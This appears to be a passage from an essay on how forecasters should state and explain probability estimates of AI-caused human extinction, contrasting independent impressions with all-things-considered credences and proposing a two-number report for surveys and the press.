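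Suppose someone gets a 10 per cent risk by multiplying a 0.5 chance that machines will outperform people at every task by 2042, a 0.4 chance that people then lose control of them, and a 0.5 chance that this kills everyone. A reader who thinks loss of control is much less likely, say 0.1, can change that number and get 2.5 per cent. The reader can also ask where each number came from. This person took the 0.5 for 2042 from the AI Impacts survey and worked out the other two herself, so her 10 per cent is partly an impression and partly deference. If ten people all borrow the same 0.5 and it should have been 0.2, all ten results are two and a half times too high, and averaging them won't reveal the error.

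Publishing the reasons for a number is also the best answer to Shendruk, who objects that the 10 per cent sounds scientific but has no data to support it. A probability doesn't need data on past extinctions, as long as other people can examine the reasons for it. But publishing the reasons won't end the dispute. Kelly thinks that someone who reads the evidence correctly deserves more confidence than someone who misreads it, and each side of the AI risk debate thinks it has read the evidence correctly.

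Phenomenal conservatism requires the least of the speaker. If catastrophe seems likely to Irving when he thinks it through, he has some justification for believing it is, though he surely knows how many informed people disagree, which weakens that justification. His readers need a reason to trust him before his impression gives them any justification. SMARTmania reports that he compared the risk to a coin toss, which may be closer to how things seem to him than "50 per cent" is.

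### Is it misleading to state an impression as a bare probability?

A forecaster whose independent impression is 2 per cent but whose all-things-considered credence is 26 per cent misleads readers if she tells a newspaper that the chance of extinction is 2 per cent. They will take that figure as her actual degree of confidence, which is thirteen times as high. The radiologist would mislead her patient in the same way if she called the shadow probably harmless while ordering a biopsy.

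Someone could defend her by appealing to convention, as Goldberg does for philosophers, whose listeners don't expect them to believe every view they assert. Some forum communities have a similar understanding about impressions. Newspaper readers don't, so they have no reason to suspect that an expert who says "I think it's 2 per cent" would bet at quite different odds. Adding "personally" doesn't help, for the reason Hubinger's post illustrates.

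Reporting only the 26 is honest about her confidence, but it can still mislead someone who is collecting opinions. Barnett advises a doctor who gives a second opinion to consider how the patient will use it. If the patient plans to weigh the two doctors equally, the second doctor may reasonably give her inclination, because otherwise the first doctor's judgment will count for too much. So the forecaster should give her impression to the survey and her all-things-considered credence to the reader who will hear from nobody else, and tell both which one they are getting.

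If people don't label their numbers as impressions or credences, they can also report whichever suits their cause. Suppose five people have impressions of 40 per cent and five have impressions of 2 per cent, a mean of 21, and all ten have a credence of 20 per cent after taking account of each other's views. If all ten want to raise the alarm and report the higher of their two numbers, the mean report is 30 per cent. The group has then exaggerated its credence by half, although each person has reported a figure that is in some sense her own.

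### What to put in a two-number report

A forecaster who wants to serve both kinds of listener could write something like this:

> On my own reading of the arguments, set out in the attached essay, there is about a 2 per cent chance that AI will cause human extinction before 2100. I had seen several published estimates before I reached that figure. I give one other forecaster, who says 50 per cent, the same weight as my own reading, so my overall estimate is about 26 per cent.

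A listener who wants one person's best guess can use the 26. Someone pooling estimates can use the 2, and can check whether the other forecaster is already in her list. If she thinks the other forecaster doesn't deserve equal weight, she can recalculate the 26 with different weights. The event and the date are in the same sentence as the number, so a journalist who shortens the statement is less likely to drop them. Anyone whose estimate depends on a condition, as Williams's does, would have to state the condition too.

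The admission about published estimates matters because a forecaster who has seen "10 per cent" many times may have anchored on it, even if she gives other people's opinions no weight. She can't undo this by labelling her number an impression, but she can say when she formed it, or point to an earlier record if she has one. She should also give round figures, because the 26 looks more exact than either of the rough guesses it came from.

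Giving two numbers is more awkward than giving one. A reader of Lewis's essay who often gives both said that this usually takes "a long clunky explanation" because good terminology is lacking. Other people can also misreport numbers that were stated carefully. The AI Futures Project complained that newspaper articles about its changing forecasts contained substantial errors, although the group had been unusually explicit about what it had predicted. If there is room to give a general audience only one figure, it should be the all-things-considered one, since people will assume that is what they are hearing.

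Surveys could easily collect both numbers. AI Impacts could ask respondents for the probability they would give based on the arguments alone, then for their probability after taking other researchers' views into account, and finally for the people or surveys they had in mind. Respondents who have followed the debate for years could not fully set aside other people's views when answering the first question, just as jurors struggle to disregard a wiretap when a judge tells them to. Even so, a large gap between the two averages would show how much researchers' estimates depend on what other researchers think, which nobody can tell from a median of 10 per cent.
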